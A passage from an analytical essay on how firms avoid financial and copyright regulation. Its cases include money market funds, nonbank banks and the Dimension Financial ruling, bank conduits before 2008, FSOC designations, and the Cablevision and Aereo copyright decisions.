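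Reason's *The New Money Market*, an enthusiastic defense of the funds, called the whole change "savers' liberation" and counted more than $600 billion that individuals had moved out of traditional savings accounts between June 1978 and April 1981. The funds held only $126.5 billion in June 1981, so most of that money went elsewhere, including into newer certificates that banks and thrifts were allowed to issue at higher rates. But the funds' defenders had a good case against the interest-rate cap, which took income from people with $3,000 in savings, spared people with $30,000, and had a justification dating from the Depression. Their case against reserves or other protection from runs is weaker, because these would have cost savers some interest but left them most of their gain.

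### The run of September 2008

A fund that promises $1.00 a share can suffer a run just as a bank can. Suppose a fund has issued 1,000 shares and its investments have fallen to $996. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, which the fund may round to $1.00. If holders of 500 shares withdraw at that price, they take $500 and leave $496 for the other 500 shares. Each remaining share is then worth 99.2 cents, which rounds to 99 cents. Those who left early have passed their share of the loss to those who stayed, so holders have a reason to leave at the first rumour of a loss. Marcia Stigum described this danger in a textbook in 1978.

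For a long time, money market funds caused little trouble. Some lost money in 1980, around 1990 and in 1994, but the firms that ran them nearly always covered the losses. During this period only one fund, in 1994, failed to pay investors the full $1.00 a share, and no wider run followed.

In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The Reserve Primary Fund, which had opened in 1972 as the first money market fund, held Lehman's commercial paper. Its investors rushed to withdraw their money, and the panic spread to other funds that held private companies' debt. Investors withdrew more than $400 billion from such funds. The funds stopped buying commercial paper, in a market already weakened by a crisis in 2007, and large companies struggled to borrow. The Treasury guaranteed existing investments in participating funds, and the Federal Reserve lent banks the money to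 buy the funds' paper. Investors received much the same protection as bank depositors, although the funds had never paid for deposit insurance or held reserves.

Regulation Q's cap on savings rates had been gone for more than twenty years, so it did not cause this run. The reforms of the 1980s had removed the funds' price advantage but not the feature that makes banks fragile. After 2008 the SEC let funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals in a crisis, but when the pandemic began in 2020, investors rushed to withdraw before the funds could do either. The SEC largely dropped those measures in 2023. Much of the money has since moved into funds that hold only government debt, where the danger is smaller.

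### A bank with one feature missing

Other firms wanted a bank with insured deposits but did not want the supervision that came with owning one. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 puts any company that controls a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve Board and largely confines it to banking and closely related business, so a retailer that bought a bank would have had to sell its shops. According to DiClemente (1983), members of Congress thought banks were unique because people use demand deposits to make payments.

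Congress started with a broad definition of a bank and narrowed it twice, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial* (reproduced on FindLaw). The 1956 Act covered every national or state bank, savings bank and trust company. This included industrial banks, which offered limited chequing services, and the Board told Congress that it saw "no reason in policy" to cover them. In 1966 Congress restricted the term to institutions whose depositors had a legal right to withdraw on demand. In 1970 it added that a bank must also make commercial loans, because the Act was meant to prevent concentrated control of business credit. Each change sensibly removed firms that posed little danger, but together they let a firm escape the definition by failing either of the two conditions.

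| | Makes commercial loans | Makes no commercial loans |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes demand deposits** | Bank | Not a bank |
| **Takes only other deposits** | Not a bank | Not a bank |

A firm could easily avoid either condition. It could keep its business loans and replace ordinary chequing accounts with NOW ("negotiable order of withdrawal") accounts. Customers pay bills from a NOW account much as they would by cheque, but the bank keeps the right, which it hardly ever uses, to demand notice before a withdrawal. Savings banks had introduced these accounts to get around the ban on interest on demand deposits, and companies now used the notice clause to escape a different law. Alternatively, a firm could keep ordinary chequing accounts and lend only to consumers, while still financing businesses indirectly by buying their commercial paper.

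People called the result a "nonbank bank". It usually had a bank charter and federal deposit insurance, and bank inspectors still examined it. But its owner was not a bank holding company, and could therefore sell furniture or insurance and buy more nonbank banks in other states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Ruling Gives Major Boost to ‘Non-Bank’ Banking*, Dimension Financial, part of a Kansas savings and loan association, wanted to open 31 of them. The evidence of avoidance is strong here, because a notice clause that banks almost never enforce has little commercial purpose apart from avoiding the rules.

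### *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial*

In 1984 the Board tried to bring nonbank banks under the Act by broadening the definitions in its regulation. Demand deposits would include any deposit that a bank paid on demand "as a matter of practice". Commercial loans would include purchases of commercial paper and certificates of deposit, and every loan except loans to individuals for personal, family, household or charitable purposes. The Board argued that nonbank banks competed unfairly with banks, mixed banking with commerce and undermined the limits on interstate banking.

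Several firms sued, and the Justice Department took their side in the Supreme Court. It stressed in its brief that Congress had "carefully defined" the regulated class by two attributes. On 22 January 1986, all eight justices who took part ruled against the Board.

Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion held that a "legal right" to withdraw deposits does not include a habit of allowing withdrawals, even if it might be sensible to treat the two alike. The meaning of "commercial loan" took more analysis because the Act did not define it. Burger relied on the financial industry's usage, in which a commercial loan is one that a lender negotiates directly with a business, and on the Board's own statements throughout the 1970s that buying commercial paper and similar instruments did not count as making commercial loans.

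The Board also argued that Congress had meant to regulate institutions "functionally equivalent" to banks. Burger accepted that there was "much to be said" for such a policy, and that NOW accounts generally served the same purpose as chequing accounts. But Congress had listed particular transactions instead of writing a functional test, and the Board had "no power to correct flaws that it perceives in the statute".

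The Board's last argument matters most for anyone drafting a rule. The Board claimed that its power under the Act to issue regulations to "prevent evasions" covered nonbank banks. The Court disagreed in a footnote, saying the Board could use that power against firms the Act already covered, but not to extend the Act to others. A general anti-avoidance clause may therefore catch a bank that disguises a forbidden transaction, but not a firm that has arranged its business so that it isn't a bank.

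Under the decision, regulators have some latitude to interpret a vague statute, but they cannot override clear wording. That latitude has shrunk since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. If an American statute covered only AI models that a developer makes available to others, an agency could not add models used in-house just because they are equally dangerous.

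### The statute of 1987 and industrial loan companies

Congress closed most of the gap in August 1987 with the Competitive Equality Banking Act. Federal deposit insurance is now enough to make an institution a bank under the 1956 Act. A firm could easily give up demand deposits or commercial loans, but few can attract the public's savings without insurance. A broader form of the old test still applies to uninsured institutions. The 1987 law let existing nonbank banks keep their status but limited their growth.

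One of the new definition's exceptions covers banks that do little except issue credit cards. In September 2026, the federal regulator of national banks conditionally approved Mission Lane's application under this exception, the first such approval in two decades (Lucy, 2026, *OCC approves first CEBA credit card bank in 20 years*).

The most controversial exception is for industrial loan companies, the modern form of the industrial banks that Congress excluded in 1966. The law firm Goodwin sets out the terms in *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026). The company needs a charter from a state, usually Utah, that on 5 March 1987 required such firms to have federal insurance or was considering a law to require it. The company must also either have no more than $100 million in assets or take no demand deposits. NOW accounts are allowed,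 so the workaround that prevailed against the Board in 1986 still works. A carmaker can therefore own an insured lender that offers everyday payment accounts without becoming a bank holding company.

For years few people objected to this, because most owners were manufacturers financing sales of their own products. When Walmart applied in 2005, banks and rival retailers objected. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which must approve every new insured bank, delayed decisions and then imposed a moratorium on applications from companies with commercial owners. It approved no new industrial loan company between 2008 and 2020.

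The FDIC has since restored part of the missing supervision. It cannot treat the owner as a bank holding company, but it can refuse to insure the lender, so its rules require the owner to sign an agreement first. The owner must agree to FDIC examinations, report on its operations each year, support the lender's capital and fill fewer than half the seats on the lender's board. These conditions do not restrict the owner's other activities, although restricting them was the main purpose of the 1956 Act.

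American policy now favours the exception. The FDIC withdrew a 2024 proposal on industrial loan company applications, as the campaign group Better Markets (2025) noted in comments to the agency, and asked the public how it should judge such applications. In January 2026 it conditionally approved Ford and General Motors, although traditional lenders have long objected that such charters let commercial firms into banking improperly (Reuters, *FDIC clears way for Ford, General Motors to set up industrial banks*, 2026). Goodwin counted four approvals by June, and says the FDIC required Ford's bank to start with $1.5 billion in capital. Nissan, however, withdrew its application in August after reviewing the project's "scope, timing and requirements" (Sanneh, *Nissan pulls ILC application*, 2026). In November the consumer lender OneMain said it had FDIC approval for a bank in Utah (PYMNTS, *OneMain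 Financial Gets FDIC Approval to Launch a Bank*, 2026).

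## Off-balance-sheet lending before 2008, and moving the boundary afterwards

The owners of nonbank banks escaped regulation because their firms did not meet the legal definition of a bank. Large commercial banks met that definition, but they could move loans into a separate company and promise to support it financially. This took the loans off the bank's balance sheet but left the bank with most of the risk. By July 2007, such companies had $1.3 trillion of short-term debt outstanding.

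The relevant rule was the capital requirement. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have put into or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In 1988 supervisors from the main financial centres agreed in Basel that an international bank should have capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary business loan counted at its full value in this calculation. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so a bank that can make the same loan with less capital saves money, as long as the borrower repays.

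### How a conduit worked

A conduit was a shell company that existed to hold financial assets and borrow against them. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, describe the usual arrangement:

1. A bank, known as the sponsor, set up the conduit and managed it.
2. The conduit bought loans or securities with three to five years to run, from the sponsor or from other firms.
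3. To pay for them, it sold asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on those assets. Most of it fell due within 30 days, when the conduit sold a new batch to repay the old one. The main buyers were money market funds.
4. The sponsor promised to provide the cash if investors stopped buying.

The conduit therefore borrowed for days at a time and lent for years, as a bank does. The funds could buy only highly rated paper, and the conduit's paper got that rating because of the sponsor's promise.

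Regulators treated that promise in one of two ways. If the sponsor had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, the promise was a credit guarantee, and the bank needed as much capital as if it had kept the loans. If the sponsor had to pay only while the assets were not in default, the promise was a liquidity guarantee, which regulators assumed covered a temporary shortage of buyers and not bad loans. Under the Basel accord, a commitment with an original maturity of up to one year required no capital, so banks commonly wrote such promises for 364 days and then renewed them.

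The weakness was the definition of default. Contracts usually tied it to something that moved slowly, such as a fall in the assets' credit rating to below investment grade or the share of borrowers who had fallen behind on payments. Suppose the bank's promise lapses once 10% of borrowers are behind, and the share climbs from 2% to 12% over five months. Investors who get nervous at 5% stop buying paper, and within about 30 days the bank has repaid them all. By the time the share reaches 10%, no outside investor is left to bear a loss.

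The table shows the capital that a bank needed for $1 billion of ordinary business loans.

| Arrangement | Share of the loans that counted | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps the loans | 100% | $80 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | $40 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of up to one year, before the US rule of 2004 | 0% | Nothing |
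| The same under the US rule of 2004 | 10% | $8 million |
| The same under Basel II's standard method, which some European banks had adopted by 2007 | 20% | $16 million |

In practice the saving would typically have been $4 million to $8 million smaller, because even a conduit with a liquidity guarantee usually had a credit guarantee on 5–10% of its assets.

### Enron and the accounting rules

The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had hidden debt in companies built much like conduits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards, then reviewed the technique. In January 2003 it issued a directive that would have put many conduits back on their sponsors' balance sheets, and it clarified the details that December. The board's chairman reasoned that a company with the risks and rewards of an operation should have that operation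 on its books.

Banks kept their advantage. In July 2004 the bank regulators decided that conduit assets would not count towards the 8% capital requirement, even if accountants put them on the balance sheet. Sponsors would instead count 10% of what they had promised under short liquidity guarantees. The rule barred a qualifying guarantee from paying for assets that were 90 days or more overdue, but an investor whose paper fell due in 30 days could easily leave before assets were that overdue.

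American banks also had to keep a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, regardless of risk, and the accounting treatment did affect this ratio. But a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's expected loss to somebody else. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss in a default. If loans worth $1 billion have a 0.2% chance of default and would then lose half their value, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $1 million. An outsider who bought $1 million of "expected loss notes" took on that amount of loss, and the bank remained exposed to nearly all losses beyond it. One industry estimate put such notes at 0.1% of conduit assets, as in this example. Citibank restructured two large conduits and was left with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

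The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and took off again in late 2004. Acharya and colleagues take this as a sign that capital rules mattered. The timing is suggestive, but lending of every kind was booming too. The 2004 rule actually raised the charge on short guarantees, from zero to a tenth of the full charge, though it also removed the threat of the full charge.

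### The run of August 2007

Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the American market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, exceeding the total of Treasury bills, at about $940 billion. Some sponsors had promised more than they could absorb. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had issued paper worth slightly more than its core capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits had issued paper worth more than twice its own.

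At the end of July, the German bank IKB needed a rescue, partly because of its promises to a conduit called Rhineland Funding. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the overnight rate conduits paid and the rate banks charged each other jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

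Acharya and colleagues used announcements by the rating agency Moody's to identify which conduits failed to repay investors by the end of 2008. No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee failed to repay. Some conduits had weaker guarantees. Where the guarantee let the conduit delay repayment, 7.4% of the paper defaulted, and where it left part of the debt uninsured, 16.6% did. Overall, 97.5% of investors' paper was repaid in full.

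The size of the banks' losses is much less certain, because nobody published the losses on the assets. If the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, sponsors bore $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors about $2 billion to $5 billion. The evidence for this division is better than the evidence for the totals, and share prices are consistent with it. Over the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits had issued paper equal to its equity fell 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits. No such relationship was found for January to July.

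Securitization turns loans into securities that investors buy, and regulators then let banks hold less capital because the investors have taken on the risk. "Securitization without risk transfer" refers to cases where the banks kept the risk, as they did with most off-balance-sheet conduits.

### Evidence of motive

Conduits saved banks capital, but banks might have sponsored them for other reasons, such as earning fees or offering customers cheaper credit. Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on all 938 conduits the agency rated between 2001 and 2009 and compared them with the accounts of 126 large American and European banks.

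Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, sponsored 74% of the paper outstanding at the start of 2007, and liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it. Banks with less equity relative to total assets used these guarantees more. A fall of one standard deviation in that ratio was associated with an increase in guaranteed paper equal to about 10% of equity, compared with an average level of about 25% of equity. The official capital ratio had no reliable relationship with the use of guarantees, but conduits improved that ratio, so a bank short of capital could use them to look healthy.

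Banks with thin equity may simply have taken more risks of every kind. Conduits with credit guarantees offer a test, because they exposed banks to nearly the same risks without reducing the capital they had to hold. The study found no significant link between banks' equity and their use of these conduits, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because commercial banks had so little credit-guaranteed paper, on average 1.8% of equity, that a real link would have been hard to detect.

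Two other findings persuade me more than the regressions do, or would persuade most readers who distrust them.

Spain and Portugal required the same capital for loans in a conduit as for loans on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Conduits also made little financial sense without the capital saving. The few banks that disclosed their revenue from conduits earned about 0.1% a year on what they had promised, or $1 million on $1 billion. If equity costs five percentage points more than debt, holding $80 million of capital against that $1 billion would have cost an extra $4 million a year, leaving the bank with a $3 million loss. This estimate is rough, and the extra cost of equity is an assumption, but conduits would have lost money even at half that cost.

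In an earlier discussion paper, Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage, which means using a gap between rules to lower a firm's costs, "the main motive". The published article called it "an important motive". The more cautious wording fits the evidence, which is still stronger evidence of avoidance than the case of money market funds, which outlived the interest-rate cap that had helped create them.

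### Closing the conduit gap

The accounting board replaced its test in June 2009, with effect from 2010. A company must now put a vehicle on its balance sheet if it has power over the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. Selling a small share of the expected loss no longer keeps a conduit off the balance sheet of a sponsor that still runs it and guarantees its debt. In January 2010 the bank regulators abolished their exclusion for conduit assets, with an optional transition during that year. The $1 billion of loans then needed $80 million of capital again, whether the bank held them itself or in the conduit.

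This repair took about eight years from the review that followed Enron. The delay had little to do with legal powers, because the sponsors of conduits were already regulated banks. In the *Dimension* case, by contrast, the Federal Reserve wanted to regulate nonbank banks but the statute did not allow it. Regulators had the accountants' warning about conduits in 2003 and chose a charge of one-tenth.

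### Goodhart's boundary problem

Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former Bank of England adviser, described the general problem during the crisis. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, Goodhart (2008) argues that a rule that constrains firms lowers profits inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it, so business moves out. Since a rule that costs firms nothing causes no such movement, some leakage is a sign that a rule is having an effect, and tightening the rule will tend to increase it.

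He applied the argument to his own proposal for capital requirements that vary over time and to "narrow banking", which would confine deposit-taking banks to very safe assets. Better returns elsewhere would tempt savers in good years, and they would rush back to the safe banks during a panic.

Britain offers a fairly direct test of the boundary problem, because its regulator set capital requirements bank by bank before the crisis. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek found that banks lent less when their requirement rose, while British branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries, lent more. The branches' extra lending offset about a third of the reduction, so it weakened the rule's effect but did not cancel it.

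Conduits only partly fit Goodhart's account. The assets moved outside the regulatory boundary, but the sponsors' guarantees left the banks with the losses. A regulator who looked only at where activity had gone would have missed the larger danger, that banks were still exposed to the assets and held almost no capital against them.

### Designating firms one at a time

After the crisis, Congress gave regulators a way to move the boundary without a new statute. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs and which consists mainly of the heads of the financial regulators. Section 113 lets the council place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or the nature of its business could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the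 chair, must agree.

A company normally falls under this power only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets is financial. But Congress added an exception for evasion, which the Federal Reserve did not have in 1986. If a company organizes itself to evade the law, and its financial activities could threaten stability, the council can put those activities under supervision.

The council designated four companies. In 2013 it chose two insurers, AIG and Prudential Financial, along with General Electric's lending arm, GE Capital. It added a third insurer, MetLife, in December 2014.

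MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the company's designation. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, it instead assumed distress and considered only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. The judge also faulted the council for not properly estimating the losses that MetLife's failure would cause others, and for refusing to consider what designation would cost the company.

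Both sides have a reasonable argument. Supervision that costs a company billions could weaken it, and a regulator that doesn't have to estimate the odds of failure could designate almost any large firm. But such estimates tend to be least reliable when they matter most. In August 2007, the head of AIG's derivatives unit told investors that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on its insurance-like contracts on debt. Thirteen months later, the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to keep it from failing.

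The other designations ended too. GE Capital's ended in June 2016, after the firm sold more than half its assets. This is arguably how the power should work, since the firm escaped supervision by becoming less dangerous. The council released AIG in September 2017, the government dropped its appeal in the MetLife case in January 2018, and the council released Prudential that October. No company has been under designation since.

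Policy has changed with each administration. Under guidance from 2019, the Financial Stability Oversight Council was to deal first with risky activities across the industry and to designate single firms only as a last resort, after weighing costs and benefits. The council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed those requirements. In March 2026 the council proposed to restore them. *Back to the Future* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes the result as a longer and narrower path to designation. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), another law firm, the council would designate a company only if a risk "cannot be, or is not, adequately addressed through an activities-based approach".

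The council cannot regulate activities itself. It can only make recommendations to the agency in charge, which may decline them. This limits an activities-based approach, which sounds broader than designation because it covers a practice at any firm that adopts it. The fund industry welcomed the proposal in the Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Campaign groups objected in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that it would make risky firms harder to designate.

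In July the council was still working towards a final text (U.S. Treasury, 2026). At its next meeting, on 29 September, it voted on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). The change may make little practical difference for now. The committee responsible for designations did not meet in the five years the inspectors audited, although its charter requires quarterly meetings (Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, 2026). The inspectors were told that nobody had identified a company to designate.

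### How much finance lies outside

In *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) at the Federal Reserve estimated that the regulated share of American financial institutions' assets rose from about 65% in 1980 to about 75% in 2020, although Goodhart's argument might suggest a decline. They counted an institution's assets as regulated if a regulator supervises its soundness.

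Activity moved towards regulated institutions during the credit boom of the 1980s but away from them during the boom that ended in 2008, a shift that the trend obscures. Arseneau and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat such a shift as a warning sign, but make no claim about its cause.

Their result depends heavily on how they sorted the institutions. They count mutual funds as regulated and pension funds as unregulated, and their data leave out hedge funds and private equity. They also move the vehicles that issue asset-backed securities into the regulated group after 2016, when new rules made issuers keep some of the risk, so part of the recent rise reflects a change in the law rather than a change in where firms do business. Regulated institutions also face very different rules. Banks held about two-thirds of regulated assets in the early 1980s and only about a third by 2020,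 but the main tools for making the system safer in a boom, stress tests and adjustable capital requirements, work through banks.

Nonbanks held 51.0% of the world's financial assets at the end of 2024, or $256.8 trillion, and banks held 38.0%. These are the latest figures in the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Nonbank assets grew by 9.4% in 2024, twice as fast as bank assets.

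This growth is not evidence of evasion. The nonbank total includes insurers and pension funds, which have their own rules and mostly do not do what banks do. The total also rises with share prices, which accounted for more than 85% of equity funds' 22.4% growth in 2024. If banks and equity funds each start with $100 and share prices rise by 22%, the funds' share of the total goes from 50% to 55% although nobody has moved any business. Bond funds grew mainly because investors put new money into them, but that does not show whether the investors wanted to avoid bank rules or just wanted bonds.

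The Financial Stability Board therefore also publishes a narrower measure, limited to nonbanks whose lending may carry bank-like risks or exploit gaps between rules. It came to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of financial assets. This measure is more relevant to the boundary problem, but the board acknowledges that it may overstate the danger because it does not account for safeguards already in place. The economist Gustavo Pessoa adds, in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the move of lending out of banks after 2008 did not necessarily make the system worse, since other lenders can spread risk and support investment. Evidence of evasion would have to look more like the evidence on conduits. Spanish and Portuguese banks did not sponsor conduits, and their capital rules offered no saving for doing so.

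Regulators cannot yet do that kind of analysis for private credit, the loans that nonbanks negotiate directly with companies. The countries that supplied estimates to the board found about $0.5 trillion of it, while commercial estimates range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Not every country took part, and those that did had no standard definition. Some could not tell whether a nonbank had made a loan itself or bought it from a bank.

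## Copyright and retransmitted television: a broad definition that held

In each case so far, from the GPL to bank conduits, a rule became less effective when delivery changed. These cases are a biased sample, because a rule that keeps working through a change in technology seldom gets a name like "the ASP loophole". One rule that kept working is a definition in American copyright law. Congress wrote it in 1976 with cable television in mind, but it turned out to cover an internet service that started in 2012, even though the company had designed its equipment to fall outside the wording.

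### Two wins for cable television

Copyright law gives an owner a list of exclusive rights, and a use that is not on the list needs no permission. The Copyright Act of 1909 included the right to perform a work in public. Courts had decided that broadcasting was a performance, so a television station needed a licence to show a film. Early cable companies put up a good antenna and ran a wire from it to people's homes, without broadcasting anything themselves.

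In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a cable television company was performing the films it carried. Fortnightly served Clarksburg and Fairmont in West Virginia, where hills blocked most signals. Its antennas picked up five stations 52 to 82 miles away, and more than half the households in both towns paid $3.75 to $5 a month for the service. United Artists had licensed its films to the stations but not to Fortnightly.

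Congress did not know about television in 1909, so its intentions were little help. The lower court had asked how much the company did to bring a film to the viewer. The justices rejected that test because it might also cover a shop that sold television sets. They asked instead what function the company served, and wrote: "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." The majority reasoned that a man who ran a cable from an antenna on a hill to his own house would only be watching television, and that it made no difference if a business owned the antenna.

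Abe Fortas, the only dissenter among the six justices who took part, complained that this "functional" test was vague. He pointed out that a television camera in a theatre serves the same function as a spectator's eye. He preferred to follow a 1931 decision that a hotel performed music when it piped a radio broadcast into its rooms.

The copyright owners had better facts in *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974). Cable companies were now importing stations that no local antenna could receive. A cable company in Farmington, New Mexico, carried a Los Angeles station although at least 113 others were as close or closer. Owners sold repeat showings market by market, so an imported broadcast could reduce what a station near Farmington would pay for the same film. The Court still ruled that relaying a broadcast was a viewer's function at any distance, though three justices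 dissented at least in part.

William Douglas applied the same test and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought a company that fetched programmes from hundreds of miles away, made some of its own and sold advertising was functioning as a broadcaster. Asking about function therefore settled little, because the justices could describe the company's function in two ways.

Both majorities left the problem to Congress, which in 1955 had authorised studies for a new copyright act. The House had removed a cable clause from its bill in 1967, and later bills stalled, apparently because they affected so many competing interests.

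### The 1976 definitions

Congress finally replaced the 1909 Act in 1976. The new law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, builds up the idea of a public performance in steps:

- To perform a film or programme is to show its images in any sequence or to make its sounds audible.
- To transmit a performance is to communicate it "by any device or process" so that images or sounds arrive somewhere else.
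- Someone who transmits a performance "to the public" performs publicly, whether people receive it in the same place or separate places, and at the same time or different times.
- A device or process means one "now known or later developed".

This wording is functional because it describes a result, that pictures or sounds leave one place and reach the public in another. A company can replace the antenna, the cable or the whole network and still meet the description. In its report on the bill, a House of Representatives committee said that performing could involve "techniques and systems not yet in use or even invented". It also gave cable retransmission as an example of performing, which reversed the two Supreme Court decisions.

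The definition of performing is broad enough to cover turning on a television at home. The committee deliberately stated the right broadly, then limited it by requiring that the performance be public and by adding specific exceptions. The exception in section 111 lets cable systems carry broadcasts without the copyright owners' consent, as long as they pay a fee set by law. Cable companies had paid nothing before, but this licence spared them from negotiating with the owner of every programme, which probably made the broad definition easier for them to accept.

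### Cablevision's remote recorder

Under the new definitions, a television service could hardly argue that it performed nothing, but it had a better chance of arguing that it did not perform "to the public". The cable company Cablevision relied on that phrase after announcing a remote video recorder in March 2006. When a customer pressed "record" on a remote control, the system saved the programme to space reserved for that customer on a central hard disk. When the customer pressed "play", the system sent that recording only to that customer's cable box.

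One shared recording would have been much cheaper to store. If 10,000 customers record the same programme and each recording takes up 2 gigabytes, separate copies need 20,000 gigabytes, while a shared copy needs 2. But a service that sends everybody the same copy looks like video on demand, which requires a licence.

Film studios and television networks sued Cablevision, and a district judge ruled for them without a trial, since nobody disputed the facts. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed that decision in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). It read the statute to depend on who could receive a particular transmission. Only one household could receive each playback, so the playback was not "to the public". The studios wanted the court to count everyone who received the same programme. The judges replied that no transmission would then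 ever be private, and that a man who sent a recording from his den to his bedroom would be performing in public. They also held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the recordings.

The danger in this reading was that any distributor could make its transmissions private, and stop paying for performances, by making a separate copy for each customer. The court said that its decision did not "generally permit" companies to escape all copyright liability in this way, and that copyright owners might still sue over unauthorised copying or over a company's contribution to its customers' infringement. But its reasoning left room for other companies to use the method to avoid liability for performances.

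### Aereo's antennas

Aereo took the method further in 2012. A subscriber chose a programme that was on the air from Aereo's website, and Aereo assigned that person one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a central warehouse. The antenna picked up the broadcast, a server saved it in the subscriber's own folder, and Aereo began streaming it from there a few seconds later. If two people watched the same programme, Aereo used two antennas and made two copies. Cablevision had licences for the channels its customers recorded, but Aereo had none.

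| Service | Antenna | Who could receive one transmission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable television under the 1909 Act | Shared | All subscribers | No performance (1968 and 1974) |
| Cable television under the 1976 Act | Shared | All subscribers | Public performance, allowed for a fee |
| Cablevision's remote recorder | None of the customer's own; Cablevision supplied the channels | One household | Not a public performance (2008) |
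| Aereo | One for each viewer | One subscriber | Public performance (2014) |

Aereo's design was avoidance by every test used so far. One large antenna could have served everybody, and the only reason to use thousands of tiny ones was legal. Two of the three appeals judges followed the Cablevision decision and refused to stop the service. The third, Denny Chin, had ruled against Cablevision as a district judge. He dissented, calling Aereo's system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance".

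The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three on 25 June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc* (2014). WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces Stephen Breyer's majority opinion and Antonin Scalia's dissent.

Breyer first asked whether Aereo performed or merely supplied equipment with which its subscribers performed. He conceded that the words of the Act did not clearly answer this. But Congress had changed the law to cover cable companies, and Aereo was "substantially similar" to them. It owned the equipment, kept it outside its customers' homes and sold them broadcasts almost live. A cable system sent out every channel all the time, while Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber chose a program. Breyer thought this difference was too small to matter, since a cable viewer in 1968 also chose what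 to watch by turning a knob.

Breyer then asked whether the performance was public. Aereo argued that each stream was a separate performance for one person. Breyer answered that a single performance can reach people through many transmissions, just as someone can send friends the same message in separate emails. Under the statute, members of the public may receive a performance "at different times", which would be impossible if only a single transmission counted. He treated making a personal copy first as just another "process" for transmitting the performance. He also asked why, if Aereo were right, every cable company couldn't install the same technology and stop paying.

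Scalia agreed that Aereo's service should not be allowed, but thought the majority had damaged the law to stop it. Lower courts had held a company directly liable only if it took some deliberate action towards the copyrighted work, which usually meant choosing it, as Netflix chooses the films it offers. At a copy shop, the customers choose what to photocopy, so they do the copying, although the shop may be liable for helping them. Scalia compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He said that the networks still had other claims against Aereo, and that if those failed, Congress should close the loophole.

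He also complained that a "looks-like-cable-TV" test had no criteria. If the test depended on live television, Aereo could avoid it by making subscribers wait until a programme had finished, so that a one-hour show starting at 7 p.m. could be watched any time after 8. If the test covered every service that recorded broadcasts at a customer's request, it would include the remote recorders that the majority said it was not ruling on. Breyer offered no boundary that answered this objection.

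### How much the wording decided

The Supreme Court had refused to reason this way about nonbank banks in 1986, because Congress had defined a bank by two particular activities. The wording of the 1976 Copyright Act was much broader. The phrase "any device or process" covered the personal copies, and "at different times" covered the separate streams.

The wording did less to settle who performs, the question that divided the justices. Breyer's answer depended on the Act's history, which existed only because cable companies had won two earlier cases. Those rulings gave Congress a specific result to reverse and the Court a specific business to compare Aereo with. Courts will probably find an equally broad definition harder to apply if a legislature writes it before any such dispute. This is also only one case, and three of the nine justices dissented.

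The definition was also slow to enforce. The networks lost in two courts before they won, and Aereo operated for more than two years in the meantime. They could at least learn how the service worked, because anyone could subscribe and the company described its system in detail. Broad wording would have helped them less against a service they could not observe.

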